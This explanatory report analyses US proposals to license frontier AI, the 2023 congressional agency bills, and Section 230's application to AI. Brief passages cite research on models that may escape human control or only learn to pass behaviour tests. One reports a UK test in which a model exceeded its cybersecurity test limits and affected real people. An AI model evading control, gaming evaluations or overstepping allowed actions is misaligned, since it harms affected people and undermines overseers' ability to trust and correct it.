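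Smith appeared beside Altman at the May 2025 hearing and focused on infrastructure, skills and exports, so licensing had at least become a lower priority for Microsoft. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) lists Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as the five most vocal major developers on the subject, and describes their ideas as a variety of proposals without clear rules. A company that called for federal regulation in 2026 could therefore mean anything from funding more government tests to letting an official stop a release.

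IBM's position has changed least. The Daily Tribune (2025) reported an IBM executive repeating the company's call for open innovation instead of "an AI licensing regime." In April 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown striking new abilities, IBM (2026) argued that AI had become too important for its safety to depend on secrecy, and that open software with broad scrutiny was the better approach. IBM CEO Arvind Krishna still favors regulating how AI is used. He said in an interview that banking regulators had never treated AI as a separate technology and were always going to regulate what banks did with it (Fox Business, *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*).

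## Could licensing advanced AI models work?

A company can support licensing for selfish reasons and still be right that it would make people safer. The main argument for licensing is that lawsuits and fines come after the harm. That works well enough for most products, because a company can pay its victims and fix or withdraw what it sold. But lawsuits and fines wouldn't do much about an engineered epidemic, or about a dangerous model that thousands of people had already downloaded. If a release could cause harm on that scale, the government would have to stop it beforehand.

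### The case for permission before release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gives the fullest version of this argument. Its 24 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and it came out the same month as the subcommittee's second hearing.

The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" described three difficulties with the most capable models. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model can do, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until after release. They also cannot reliably prevent misuse, because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it. Finally, models spread to people who could not have built them. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could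 build one. Competitors also commonly matched or beat a new result within one or two years.

Anderljung and colleagues thought a license to deploy a model might not be enough, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies can use unreleased models internally. A license to develop models could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. Some existing rules also apply before a product is sold. American companies need a special certificate to test an experimental aircraft. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules and admit inspectors, even if they sell nothing.

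But the group was more cautious than the senators. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules seemed inadequate. They wrote that requiring licenses for the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the danger warranted. Two months later, Blumenthal and Hawley gave GPT-4 as an example of a model whose developer would need a license.

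Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubted that AI warranted this treatment. They recalled a similar alarm in 2010, when scientists announced a cell with a synthetic genome and Congress held a hearing. Commentators feared that amateurs would soon build bioweapons at home, but most of these amateurs turned out to be beginners. They also found that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers toward a pandemic virus as ChatGPT, and suggested that controls on laboratories and raw materials might do more good.

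The Wikipedia comparison looks weaker now, since novices in one of the 2026 studies did far better on biology tasks with AI than with the internet alone. The doubt about finished weapons has more support, because the laboratory trial found no clear benefit from AI. Both groups of researchers would judge a model by how much it adds to what people can already do without it.

Supporters of licensing also argue that only the government can make a company show its evidence. The experience of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, supports this argument. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic had the right to redact the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it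 could help other AI developers. This is an ordinary commercial reason, but the public has to rely on METR's word for what the removed evidence showed.

Federal testing is voluntary too. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the June 2026 executive order behind the testing explicitly rules out any reading that would authorize mandatory licensing. In September, CBS News reported that the administration had not published the testing rules it finalized in August (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

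All this is a good reason to compel disclosure, but Congress could do that without licensing, by ordering companies to hand over test results and admit inspectors, and fining those that refused. The case for licensing in particular depends on the possibility of irreversible harm.

### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

At the hearings, Marcus compared AI regulation to drug approval, Blumenthal compared it to aviation, and Graham compared it to nuclear power. Applicants must meet different requirements under each of these systems.

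| | What the applicant must show | Who does the testing | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | It is safe and effective for a stated use | The company, in trials that the FDA can halt and inspect | Controlled trials in patients, often thousands of them |
| New airliner | The design meets detailed published standards | The manufacturer, under Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supervision | Calculations, structural tests, test flights and decades of accident investigations |
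| Nuclear reactor | The plant will adequately protect the public | The applicant analyzes the design, and Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff review the analysis | Physical models, component tests, estimates of failure rates and operating records |
| Frontier AI model | No agreed standard exists | The developer, plus any outsiders it admits | Tests of dangerous abilities, attempts to defeat safeguards and a short record of incidents |

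In every case, the company does most of the testing, so it would not be unusual for AI developers to test their own models. The bigger difference is that the older regulators know what evidence to ask for. A drug company makes a claim about one drug for one condition, and a crash test imitates real crashes. Guha and colleagues note that researchers call general-purpose models "taskless" because developers do not build them for any particular job. An agency could not test every use, and many uses appear only after release.

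Licensing could also be too slow. Guha and colleagues cite a median FDA review time for drugs of 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications had fallen to 10.1 months, though researchers thought accepting less evidence might explain part of the drop. Even a ten-month review could easily last longer than an AI model stays at the frontier.

A drug also stays the same after approval, while a company may update a model every few weeks. The FDA has faced this problem with medical devices that use AI, 950 of which it had approved by August 2024. It has begun to let manufacturers describe certain future changes in their original application and then make them without applying again. An AI agency could do the same for bug fixes. The method would work less well for further training that gives a model new abilities, since the developer may not know in advance what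 those will be.

The rules for dangerous germs are a closer match for AI licensing than drug approval is, because an inspector checks whether a laboratory can keep anthrax secure without having to decide whether anthrax is safe.

### Testing cannot show that a model is safe

An agency could refuse a license to a model that failed a test, but a model that passed would be harder to judge because the testers might have missed a dangerous ability. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that the field lacked a reliable set of tests for such abilities, and they wanted the government to invest in developing them.

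Some of those tests now exist. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of tests meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. The data company Scale AI published it with the Commerce Department's testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

But tests also become less informative as models improve. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of whether AI could automate its research had saturated, meaning models scored too high for the results to reveal much. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure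 in publicly available models.

Testing what a model is inclined to do is harder than testing what it can do. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote that no settled methods existed for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behavior, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra worried that proposals for auditing AI companies were advancing faster than the science.

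Outsiders also have trouble checking a company's conclusions about its own models. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from models acting against its intentions in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and the company could have vetoed publication of their review, although it redacted nothing.

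METR had much more access when it reviewed another part of the report, but was still uncertain. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from automated research had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If experts with access to a company's private data cannot tell whether its models have crossed a threshold, a regulator would have difficulty defending a license that depends on the answer.

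This problem will probably get worse. The easiest safety argument to check is that a model is too weak to do much damage, but that argument stops being true as models improve. An agency would then have to judge the company's safeguards and how the model tends to behave, which are harder to test.

The best reply is that American regulators began licensing commercial nuclear reactors in the 1950s, long before the first full study of the odds of a major accident appeared in 1975. In the meantime, they required wide safety margins, strong containment buildings and distance from large cities. An AI agency could similarly require precautions that an inspector can check, such as security against theft, a gradual release, monitoring and a working way to shut the model down. It could also refuse to license any model in which testers had found a serious danger.

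The framework's license conditions were mostly precautions of this kind, but the senators did not clearly give the agency the power to refuse a dangerous model.

Such a license would also have to cover a model after its release. Anthropic disclosed in August that a gap in the automated filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had lasted eleven months before the company noticed. A one-time approval would not have caught the gap, but regular inspections might have.

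### Thresholds go out of date

Altman told the senators that a compute threshold was the easiest way to decide which models needed a license, but that it would have to change as algorithms improved. In June 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this a central objection in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They noted that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

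That is a halving about every 15 months. At that pace, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million eight and a half years later. The rates Amodei gave the subcommittee in July 2023 combine better algorithms with faster chips. At those rates, the cost would fall to $1 million in three to four and a half years, if the faster chips cost no more.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, had cost less than $1 million to train. Their figures of 384 chips running for 60 days, at $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, give a range of about $0.8 million to $2.3 million, so the total is below $1 million only near the low end of the prices. Even at the high end, thousands of companies could afford to train such a model.

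If an agency raised its compute threshold as the frontier advanced, it would stop checking models as capable as the ones it used to worry about, but if it left the threshold alone, it would receive more applications every year. Guha and colleagues thought the growing number of applications could overwhelm a licensing agency, especially if licenses needed frequent renewal. Training compute is also an increasingly poor guide to ability, because a developer can improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer before it replies.

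The threshold does not have to identify dangerous models on its own, though. Anderljung and colleagues proposed computing power only as a first step in picking out models that need a closer look. Tests could then show which of those are dangerous, and the agency could revise the threshold by regulation without waiting for Congress.

Raising the threshold also makes sense if defenses improve in the meantime. A model that can help design a virus is less dangerous once the companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests. If nobody builds such defenses, licensing only postpones the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan criticized licensing because they thought it would delay the harm by a few years at most, but that delay could be very useful if governments used it well.

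### Open and foreign models would escape

A licensing law binds only the developers a government can reach. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that malicious developers could ignore the law and train a model anyway, using methods that were already public. To catch them, the government would have to monitor data centers, and this monitoring would have to become increasingly "draconian" as training became cheaper. Guha and colleagues expected evasion to be especially hard to prevent abroad. They noted that companies may alter their products to avoid export controls, and thought developers would use similar tactics to avoid AI licensing.

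This objection grew stronger in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 only four months earlier. An American licensing law could not have stopped DeepSeek from training R1 or people in other countries from downloading it.

Licensing could still affect the companies that have usually developed new abilities first, because most of them have offices, data centers and customers in the United States. It could also cover foreign companies that sell access to their models in the country, just as foreign drug makers need FDA approval to sell to American patients. Licensing would then delay the spread of a dangerous ability but not prevent it.

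How useful a delay is depends on the danger. A few months might be enough for software companies to fix many of the flaws a new model could find, before attackers had a model as capable, but it would not be enough to develop and stockpile vaccines against new viruses.

A license could matter most when a company decides whether to publish a model's weights, because it cannot take them back. Anderljung and colleagues considered open models an important public good but thought developers might need to hold back the most capable ones until they knew how to release them safely. They compared this to security researchers keeping a flaw secret until the software company has had time to fix it.

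Withholding models also has a downside for safety because, as Guha and colleagues note, much of what outsiders know about large models comes from research on open ones. Refusing an American company permission to publish a model would achieve little if an equally capable Chinese model were already available. An agency should therefore judge a release by what it adds to the models people can already download.

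### Licensing would protect big companies

Licensing can keep new companies out of a market by making it more expensive to enter. Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new drug to market, based on 63 products that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018. But that figure covers research and development, including trials a responsible company would run anyway, so it greatly overstates the cost of getting approval.

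For developers of the most advanced models, the cost of training is already a higher barrier than a license is likely to be. A company that can spend $100 million on one model can also pay for tests and lawyers. A license would be a much heavier burden for a small company adapting someone else's model, and the framework risked imposing that burden because it also covered high-risk uses. Licensing only the most capable models would mostly avoid this problem, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for smaller developers that still needed a license.

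Kapoor and Narayanan argued that concentration is itself dangerous. When thousands of applications depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, and a job applicant whom the model rates poorly may be rejected for every job at once. These risks are real, but they exist without licensing. Kapoor and Narayanan cited GPT-3.5 as a model that thousands of applications already shared.

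Their two main claims are also in some tension, since a rule that nobody can enforce would not keep many competitors out. Both could be partly true if honest small developers obeyed the law and reckless ones ignored it. That would be the worst outcome, and the risk of it is another reason to license only a few developers that inspectors can easily find.

Regulatory capture could happen even in a competitive market. Anderljung and colleagues thought it was more likely when a regulator had too little expertise and so depended on companies for information. The FAA, for example, let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX and did not fully understand the plane's flight-control software. That software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Even so, few people would argue that airliners should not need certification.

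The usual protections against regulatory capture are waiting periods before officials can join the companies they regulated, staff rotation, independent experts, and involving a wide range of groups in writing the rules. The framework included conflict-of-interest rules and a right to sue. A captured agency could not block those lawsuits unless the law let companies use their license as a defense.

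The risk of capture is a weaker reason to reject licensing because a voluntary system can be captured too. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the center will soften its findings to please the technology industry, while others think the arrangement could bring it more attention and money. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research. A licensing agency could face the same pressure, but Congress could require it to publish the reasons for its decisions, and people could challenge those decisions in court.

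### The government lacks the experts

The same report shows how far the United States is from being able to run a licensing system. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, a tenth of what Bengio said it might cost to train a single large model in 2023. A director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned a few months later. Since then, the head of its parent institute has also been its acting director. A licensing agency would need staff who could challenge OpenAI's or Anthropic's account of a model, and those people could earn far more at the companies.

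ABC News puts the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, the counterpart to CAISI, at roughly $80 million, about eight times CAISI's. In August 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test and affected real people and organizations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the test ran without the safeguards the company puts on its general-release models. Government testers found important behavior, but their test also let the model do harm, so a licensing agency would need secure facilities as well as skilled staff.

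Funding is the easier part of the problem. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and Congress could charge AI developers similar fees. The money would come from a few very rich companies, so Congress would have to ensure that the agency did not lose income by refusing a license. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June that would put the existing center into law and authorize its funding.

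Guha and colleagues share IBM's concern that a single agency could duplicate the work of existing regulators. That concern is a stronger objection to the framework's coverage of high-risk uses than to a license for frontier models, which no existing agency is responsible for examining.

### Which objections are decisive

The kind of licensing Marcus described in May 2023 cannot work yet because there is no reliable safety test. A company would have to show that a model's benefits outweighed its harms. Nobody can yet prove that for a general-purpose model, so an agency would have to refuse every applicant or accept weak evidence. Licensing also cannot keep a dangerous ability out of circulation permanently, because open and foreign models are spreading. The other three objections limit how Congress could design a license, but they do not show that it would fail.

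A narrower license could still work. It would apply to the few companies training the most capable models and require strong security, outside testing, monitoring and prompt incident reports. The agency could refuse a release if testers found a specific danger that existing models did not pose. Its approval would mean that the company had taken the required precautions and that nobody had found a good reason to block the release. This is a much weaker assurance than FDA approval, and the agency would have to say so, or the public might trust a licensed model too much.

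Even this version would take time to set up. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a short account of research by Guha and colleagues, estimates that establishing an agency and its standards would take months or years. Congress could begin with mandatory incident reports and independent audits. These would be useful on their own and give a future licensing agency evidence for its standards. Guha and colleagues also suggest trial programs in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision before licensing begins.

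The law would also have to survive in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment may protect some models or their outputs but does not rule out regulation. Due process could affect the timing of a license, because the government would need to define when a developer gains a legal interest in its model. A company that had already spent $100 million on training would have much more to lose from a refusal than one that had only submitted a plan. Congress could reduce that problem by requiring two approvals, as it traditionally did for nuclear plants, which needed one permit to build and another to operate. The first AI approval would cover security and the training plan, and the second would cover release, when the agency would have a model to test.

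## What new federal agencies did members of Congress propose in 2023?

The framework was a page of principles, so we can only guess at much of what it would have required. Between May and July 2023, members of Congress introduced three other proposals as bills, with definitions and deadlines. Senators Michael Bennet of Colorado and Peter Welch, both Democrats, proposed a commission to regulate digital platforms. Ted Lieu and two House colleagues proposed a temporary commission to advise Congress on AI. Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an agency to license the largest platforms.

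*Annotated Bibliography* (Lenhart and Ramzanali 2026) lists proposals for a federal technology regulator going back to 1991. In 2014 the law professor Ryan Calo suggested an advisory Federal Robotics Commission. Two years later Andrew Tutt, then a Justice Department lawyer, proposed an "FDA for Algorithms" that could keep an algorithm off the market until trials had shown it to be safe and effective. Marcus asked the subcommittee for roughly this kind of review in May 2023, but none of the three bills included it.

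### The Digital Platform Commission Act

Bennet first introduced his bill in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He introduced a revised version on May 18, 2023, two days after Altman testified. Axios' *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023) reported that the hearing had given the idea momentum. Welch, who had told the witnesses that Congress needed an agency, was the co-sponsor.

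The U.S. Senate's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* would have created a commission of five members, appointed by the president for five-year terms with Senate approval. No more than three could come from one party, and none could own shares in companies with a significant interest in what the commission regulated. The bill would have authorized $100 million for the first year, rising to $500 million a year from 2027, but Congress would have had to provide the money in separate spending laws. By comparison, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles mergers and consumer protection across most of the economy, had a budget of about $430 million in 2023.

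An 18-member Code Council would draft standards for the commission to adopt, change or reject. Six members would come from the platforms or their trade associations, six from public interest groups, universities and similar backgrounds, and six from technical fields such as machine learning. The council would have to vote on each standard between 180 and 360 days after starting work on it, and the commission would then take public comments for at least 45 days. Even the fastest standard would take more than seven months, about twice the time between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The commission could also write rules without the council, which would limit both the delay and the industry's influence.

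The 2023 version covered AI through two definitions. An "algorithmic process" now included using AI to generate content or make decisions. A "digital platform" now included online services offering what Nextgov's *Senators Introduce Bill to Create Digital and AI Oversight Agency* (2023) calls "content primarily generated by algorithmic processes." The bill exempted small platforms, news organizations that report their own news, and companies that do only a trivial share of their business online.

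Bennet clearly meant to cover services like ChatGPT, but his bill's wording left doubt about whether it did. A platform had to be an intermediary that helped users interact with one another "and" with sellers or the service itself. ChatGPT users in 2023 interacted with the software but rarely with each other, so OpenAI could have argued that it met only half of the definition.

OpenAI would have had an even better argument against the tougher rules for "systemically important" platforms, which needed "significant engagement among users," such as groups or shared posts, a description that fits Facebook much better than a chatbot. The commission could require these platforms to audit their algorithms and publish assessments of the harmful content they spread. Akin Gump's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023) described both as requirements, but the bill only required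 the commission to decide within 180 days whether to write such rules.

The bill also did not require permission to train or release a model. It created no license, although a passage on investigation reports mentions a "licensee" in wording that closely follows the 1934 law that set up the Federal Communications Commission. The proposed commission would have regulated online services, so a company could have trained a model without telling the commission. A developer that published a model's weights and left others to run it might not have counted as a platform.

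The commission could have demanded any information it needed from the companies it covered, ordered them to stop a practice, and made them compensate victims. A company that knowingly broke the law could have owed penalties of up to 15 percent of its annual worldwide revenue. For Meta, which took in about $117 billion in 2022, that would have been about $17.5 billion. State attorneys general could also have sued, as could anyone who claimed a platform had harmed them.

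People could also complain to the commission, which could not dismiss a complaint solely because the complainant had suffered no direct damage. This rule would have helped with the diffuse harm from misinformation that Marcus thought lawsuits handled badly.

### The Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act

Graham and Warren introduced their bill on July 27, two days after the subcommittee's second hearing. According to *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things* (Lenhart, 2023), the 158-page bill covered competition, transparency, privacy and national security. Graham had wanted a power to revoke AI companies' licenses, but the bill applied that power to dominant platforms.

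A summary from Senator Lindsey Graham's office names Facebook, Google and Amazon as examples of the companies the new commission would police. These companies would need a license to operate and could lose it if they repeatedly broke the law. The commission would share enforcement with the FTC and the Justice Department.

This license would have applied to companies whose platforms were already dominant, whereas the one Altman wanted would have depended on what a model could do. It would not have required anyone to examine a new model before its release. Revoking a license would also have been difficult, since taking away Google's would have hurt the hundreds of millions of people and businesses that depended on its services. A regulator would probably have tried every smaller penalty first, and companies could have expected this.

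The senators described the duties attached to the license in a *New York Times* article the same day. They objected on competition grounds to Google favoring its own travel services in search results. They wanted people to know how companies used their data and to be able to opt out of targeted advertising. Platforms would have to reduce harms to children such as sexual exploitation, bullying and drug sales, and families could seek redress from platforms that did not.

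Woodrow Hartzog endorsed this bill, though he later took no position on licensing AI at the subcommittee's September hearing. In a statement released by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2023), he said the bill would turn dominant platforms away from "exploitative business models." He may have supported this bill because it tied the license to duties about how a company treats people.

Some AI developers would have needed a license, but mostly because of their other businesses. Google would have been covered for its search engine and Meta for its social networks. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have needed one, because ChatGPT had an enormous audience but the company was tiny compared with Google or Amazon. Anthropic, which had few consumer users in mid-2023, would almost certainly not have needed one. Graham and Warren wrote that the commission could respond to new risks such as generative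 AI, but they did not design the license for small laboratories with dangerous models.

### The National AI Commission Act

Lieu, the Republican Ken Buck of Colorado and the Democrat Anna Eshoo of California introduced the *National AI Commission Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023) on June 20. The bill would have set up a temporary body within the legislative branch to study which agencies already oversaw AI, whether they were able to do it well, and what new structure the country might need. It would not have regulated anyone. One of the body's tasks was to judge whether it was feasible to oversee powerful general-purpose systems. Three months later, the framework proposed a licensing agency to oversee them.

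The commission would have 20 members, ten chosen by each party. The president would appoint eight, four of them from lists drawn up by the other party's leaders in Congress, and the leaders of both parties in each chamber would appoint the rest. Members would need a background in computer science, civil society, industry or government, and no one field could hold a majority.

The commission would publish an interim report within six months of the appointment of its last member, a final report six months later, and a follow-up within another year. It would then close. The final report would recommend a "comprehensive, binding regulatory framework." If the bill had become law on the day Lieu introduced it, the follow-up would have been due by August 2025, shortly before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill on evaluating advanced AI.

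Study commissions let politicians postpone decisions, and the sponsors seem to have expected that complaint. The bill stated that Congress could legislate on AI while the commission worked, and it asked for any urgent proposals in the interim report. A more practical weakness was that the bill required federal agencies, but not AI companies, to give the commission information. The commission would have had to recommend rules for frontier models without any right to see the best evidence about them. If a company refused to hand over its test results, the commission could only report the refusal to congressional committees and investigators.

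Representative Ted Lieu's office said in *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* that Marcus supported the bill. It eventually had 11 sponsors, six Democrats and five Republicans, but LegiScan's *National AI Commission Act* (2023) records no action after the House sent it to the Science Committee.

The House later did some of the same work itself through a bipartisan task force led by Lieu and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Its 2024 report favored dealing with AI's risks sector by sector, which was closer to IBM's position than to Altman's. Lieu and Obernolte's American Leadership in AI Act of 2026 concentrates on technical standards, pilot programs, prizes and government purchasing, according to Nextgov's *Lieu and Obernolte introduce consolidated AI bill package* (2026). Members of Congress have also continued to propose study commissions. MeriTalk's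 *House Companion Proposal Aims to Launch Commission to Study AI, US Jobs* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill to create one on how AI is changing the economy.

### The proposals compared

| | Digital Platform Commission Act | Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act | National AI Commission Act | The framework's oversight body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal form** | Permanent five-member commission | Permanent independent, bipartisan commission | Temporary 20-member advisory body | Independent body, structure unspecified |
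| **Who is regulated** | Digital platforms, with extra rules for the most important | Digital platforms, with a license for dominant ones | Nobody | Developers of advanced general-purpose models and of models for high-risk uses |
| **Permission in advance** | No | License to operate a dominant platform, but no approval of each model | No | Apparently a license for the developer, though the text does not say at what stage |
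| **Enforcement** | Orders, penalties of up to 15 percent of revenue, suits by individuals and states | Action by the commission, FTC and Justice Department; loss of license for repeated violations | None | Audits, enforcement by the body, private suits, possibly suits by states |
| **What became of it** | Stayed in the Senate Commerce Committee; lapsed in January 2025 | Stayed in the Senate Judiciary Committee; lapsed in January 2025 | Stayed in the House Science Committee; lapsed in January 2025 | Never introduced as a bill |

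Graham was the senior Republican on the committee that received the Warren bill, but LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) shows no action there either. As of March 31, 2026, Lenhart and Ramzanali listed no new version of either platform bill. The only 2023 agency bill they listed as reintroduced was the Online Privacy Act, which would create a digital privacy agency. Eshoo and Zoe Lofgren, another California Democrat, first introduced it in 2019. In July 2026, House members from both parties introduced a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows.

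### A new agency or the existing ones

CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed the Warren–Graham bill, arguing that it would add bureaucracy when technology companies already had plenty of regulators. It listed seven bodies that already dealt with these companies, including the FTC, the Justice Department and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and pointed out that the new agency would cover competition and privacy, which the FTC already covered. It also complained that the bill was unclear about which kinds of AI the agency would regulate.

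NIST was a weak entry on the list because it writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. The FTC was a good example of an existing agency that could evidently begin work on an AI company without waiting for Congress. In July 2023, the same month Graham and Warren introduced their bill, it opened an investigation of OpenAI that looked into false statements ChatGPT had made about real people.

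When Bennet introduced the first version of his bill in 2022, he argued that the FTC and the Justice Department lacked the expert staff and resources for sustained oversight, TechTarget reported, though he did not deny that they had authority. He also thought antitrust law could not deal with biased algorithms or products that addicted children. The 2023 bill therefore required the new commission to favor computer and data scientists in hiring and to set up a research office with at least 20 employees.

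Senator Michael Bennet also argued that a commission could act faster than Congress. It could update its rules without another act of Congress. His office's summary, *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023), described Congress as offering "narrow, reactive solutions after problems have arisen." According to the bill, Congress had last passed a major law regulating technology or telecommunications in 1996, before many of the largest platforms existed, and had often created expert regulators for complex new industries.

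These are good reasons to strengthen oversight, but most don't require a new agency. Congress could have given the FTC the money and the engineers, and fixed its legal weaknesses, which include a slow procedure for writing consumer protection rules and, in most cases, no power to fine a company for a first offense. Lenhart and Ramzanali list bills from 2022 that took this approach by proposing new bureaus inside the FTC, one for privacy and one for the safety of digital services.

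Ramzanali had argued against relying on the FTC in a 2021 master's thesis on privacy regulation, concluding that the agency lacked enough authority, resources, expertise and protection from political pressure. More money would not protect it from that pressure. A new commission might not be protected either, because the president would appoint its members.

Bennet tried to prevent duplication by requiring agreements with the FTC, the Justice Department and the Federal Communications Commission, and by making other agencies consult his commission on investigations of digital platforms. But his bill would also have created some overlap. The antitrust agencies would have had to give "substantial weight" to the commission's view of a large platform's merger, and they could have blocked one even if it broke no antitrust law.

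The argument that a new agency would duplicate the FTC's work is strong against both platform bills, because they focused on competition, privacy and consumer protection, where the FTC was already active. Neither bill clearly made anyone responsible for testing frontier models before release, a job the FTC did not have.

A new agency would also have been slow to start. Under Bennet's bill, the time limits for writing rules on algorithms and children's safety began only once the Senate had confirmed three commissioners. Senators who disliked the commission could therefore have delayed its work by refusing to confirm them.

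## What would excluding AI from Section 230 have changed?

Hawley and Blumenthal's plan to exclude AI from Section 230 did not depend on a new agency, and they had introduced a bill to do it in June 2023, three months before the framework. The bill would have changed less than Hawley suggested. Many lawyers thought Section 230 already did not protect a company from lawsuits over its chatbot's own words, and in the main rulings since then AI companies have relied on other defenses. The bill would have mattered more to search engines and social networks that were adding AI to services Section 230 clearly covered.

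### How the shield works

The core sentence of Section 230 bars treating a provider or user of an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Section 230*, 2024). An information content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. If a customer posts a review falsely accusing a chef of poisoning people, the chef can sue the customer but not the review site. If the site's own staff wrote the accusation, the site is also a content provider, and the chef can sue it.

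Courts have used Section 230 to dismiss claims of negligence and housing discrimination as well as defamation. They can often do so early, before a company has spent much on lawyers and evidence. Exceptions include intellectual property claims and federal crimes.

The difficult cases involve services that do something with other people's material. Many courts ask whether the service "materially contributed" to what made the material unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of Roommates.com, a site for finding roommates. An appeals court held that Section 230 protected the site's blank box where users described the roommate they wanted, even if some descriptions were discriminatory. It did not protect a search system the site had designed to filter listings by sex, sexual orientation and whether children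 lived there.

A company can also lose protection without writing anything. Accusearch paid researchers to obtain confidential telephone records, then sold them on its website. The records came from other people, but an appeals court held that Accusearch had helped develop the information by paying for it.

### A chatbot, a search summary and a hosted image

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a local teacher, and the chatbot makes up a conviction for theft. The user supplied the teacher's name, and the training data probably included many pages about theft, but the accusation came from neither. The company running the chatbot looks like the only provider of the accusation, so Section 230 probably does not protect the company.

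Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in February 2023 that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. He was hearing arguments in *Gonzalez v. Google*, in which the family of an American student killed in an ISIS attack sued Google over YouTube's recommendations of ISIS videos. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript, Gorsuch said that search engines typically pick, choose, analyze or digest content, which he took to be protected. But he said that AI "generates poetry, it generates polemics today," and that this went further and was "not protected."

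Lawyers often cite this remark, but Gorsuch was setting up a question, and his next words were "let's assume that's right." The Court decided the case in May without interpreting Section 230.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) made a similar argument in a 2023 analysis. If a chatbot makes a claim that appears nowhere in its training data, a court could treat the claim as new information from the company. Even a new combination of real facts might resemble the Accusearch case. But CRS made no firm prediction, because products differ and courts would look closely at how each one produced the statement.

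Search summaries are harder to classify. Section 230 covers the short extracts that search engines have long shown under each link. One man sued Google over a result that wrongly suggested he had been involved in a case about indecency with a child. He lost because Google had only made small automatic changes to other people's text, such as removing spaces. Even the plaintiffs' lawyer in *Gonzalez v. Google* accepted that Google would not be liable for an extract calling someone a shoplifter, since Google did not write it.

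An AI summary that restates a web page's false accusation in new words is close to such an extract. But a summary can also add something false. In 2023 a man sued Microsoft because Bing had allegedly mixed facts about him with facts about someone with a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. Each fact might have been accurate on its original page, and the alleged libel arose only when the software combined them. In a case against Google, the company Wolf River alleges that an AI summary made claims about it that existed nowhere on the internet. The summary cited sources that did not contain those claims, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper.

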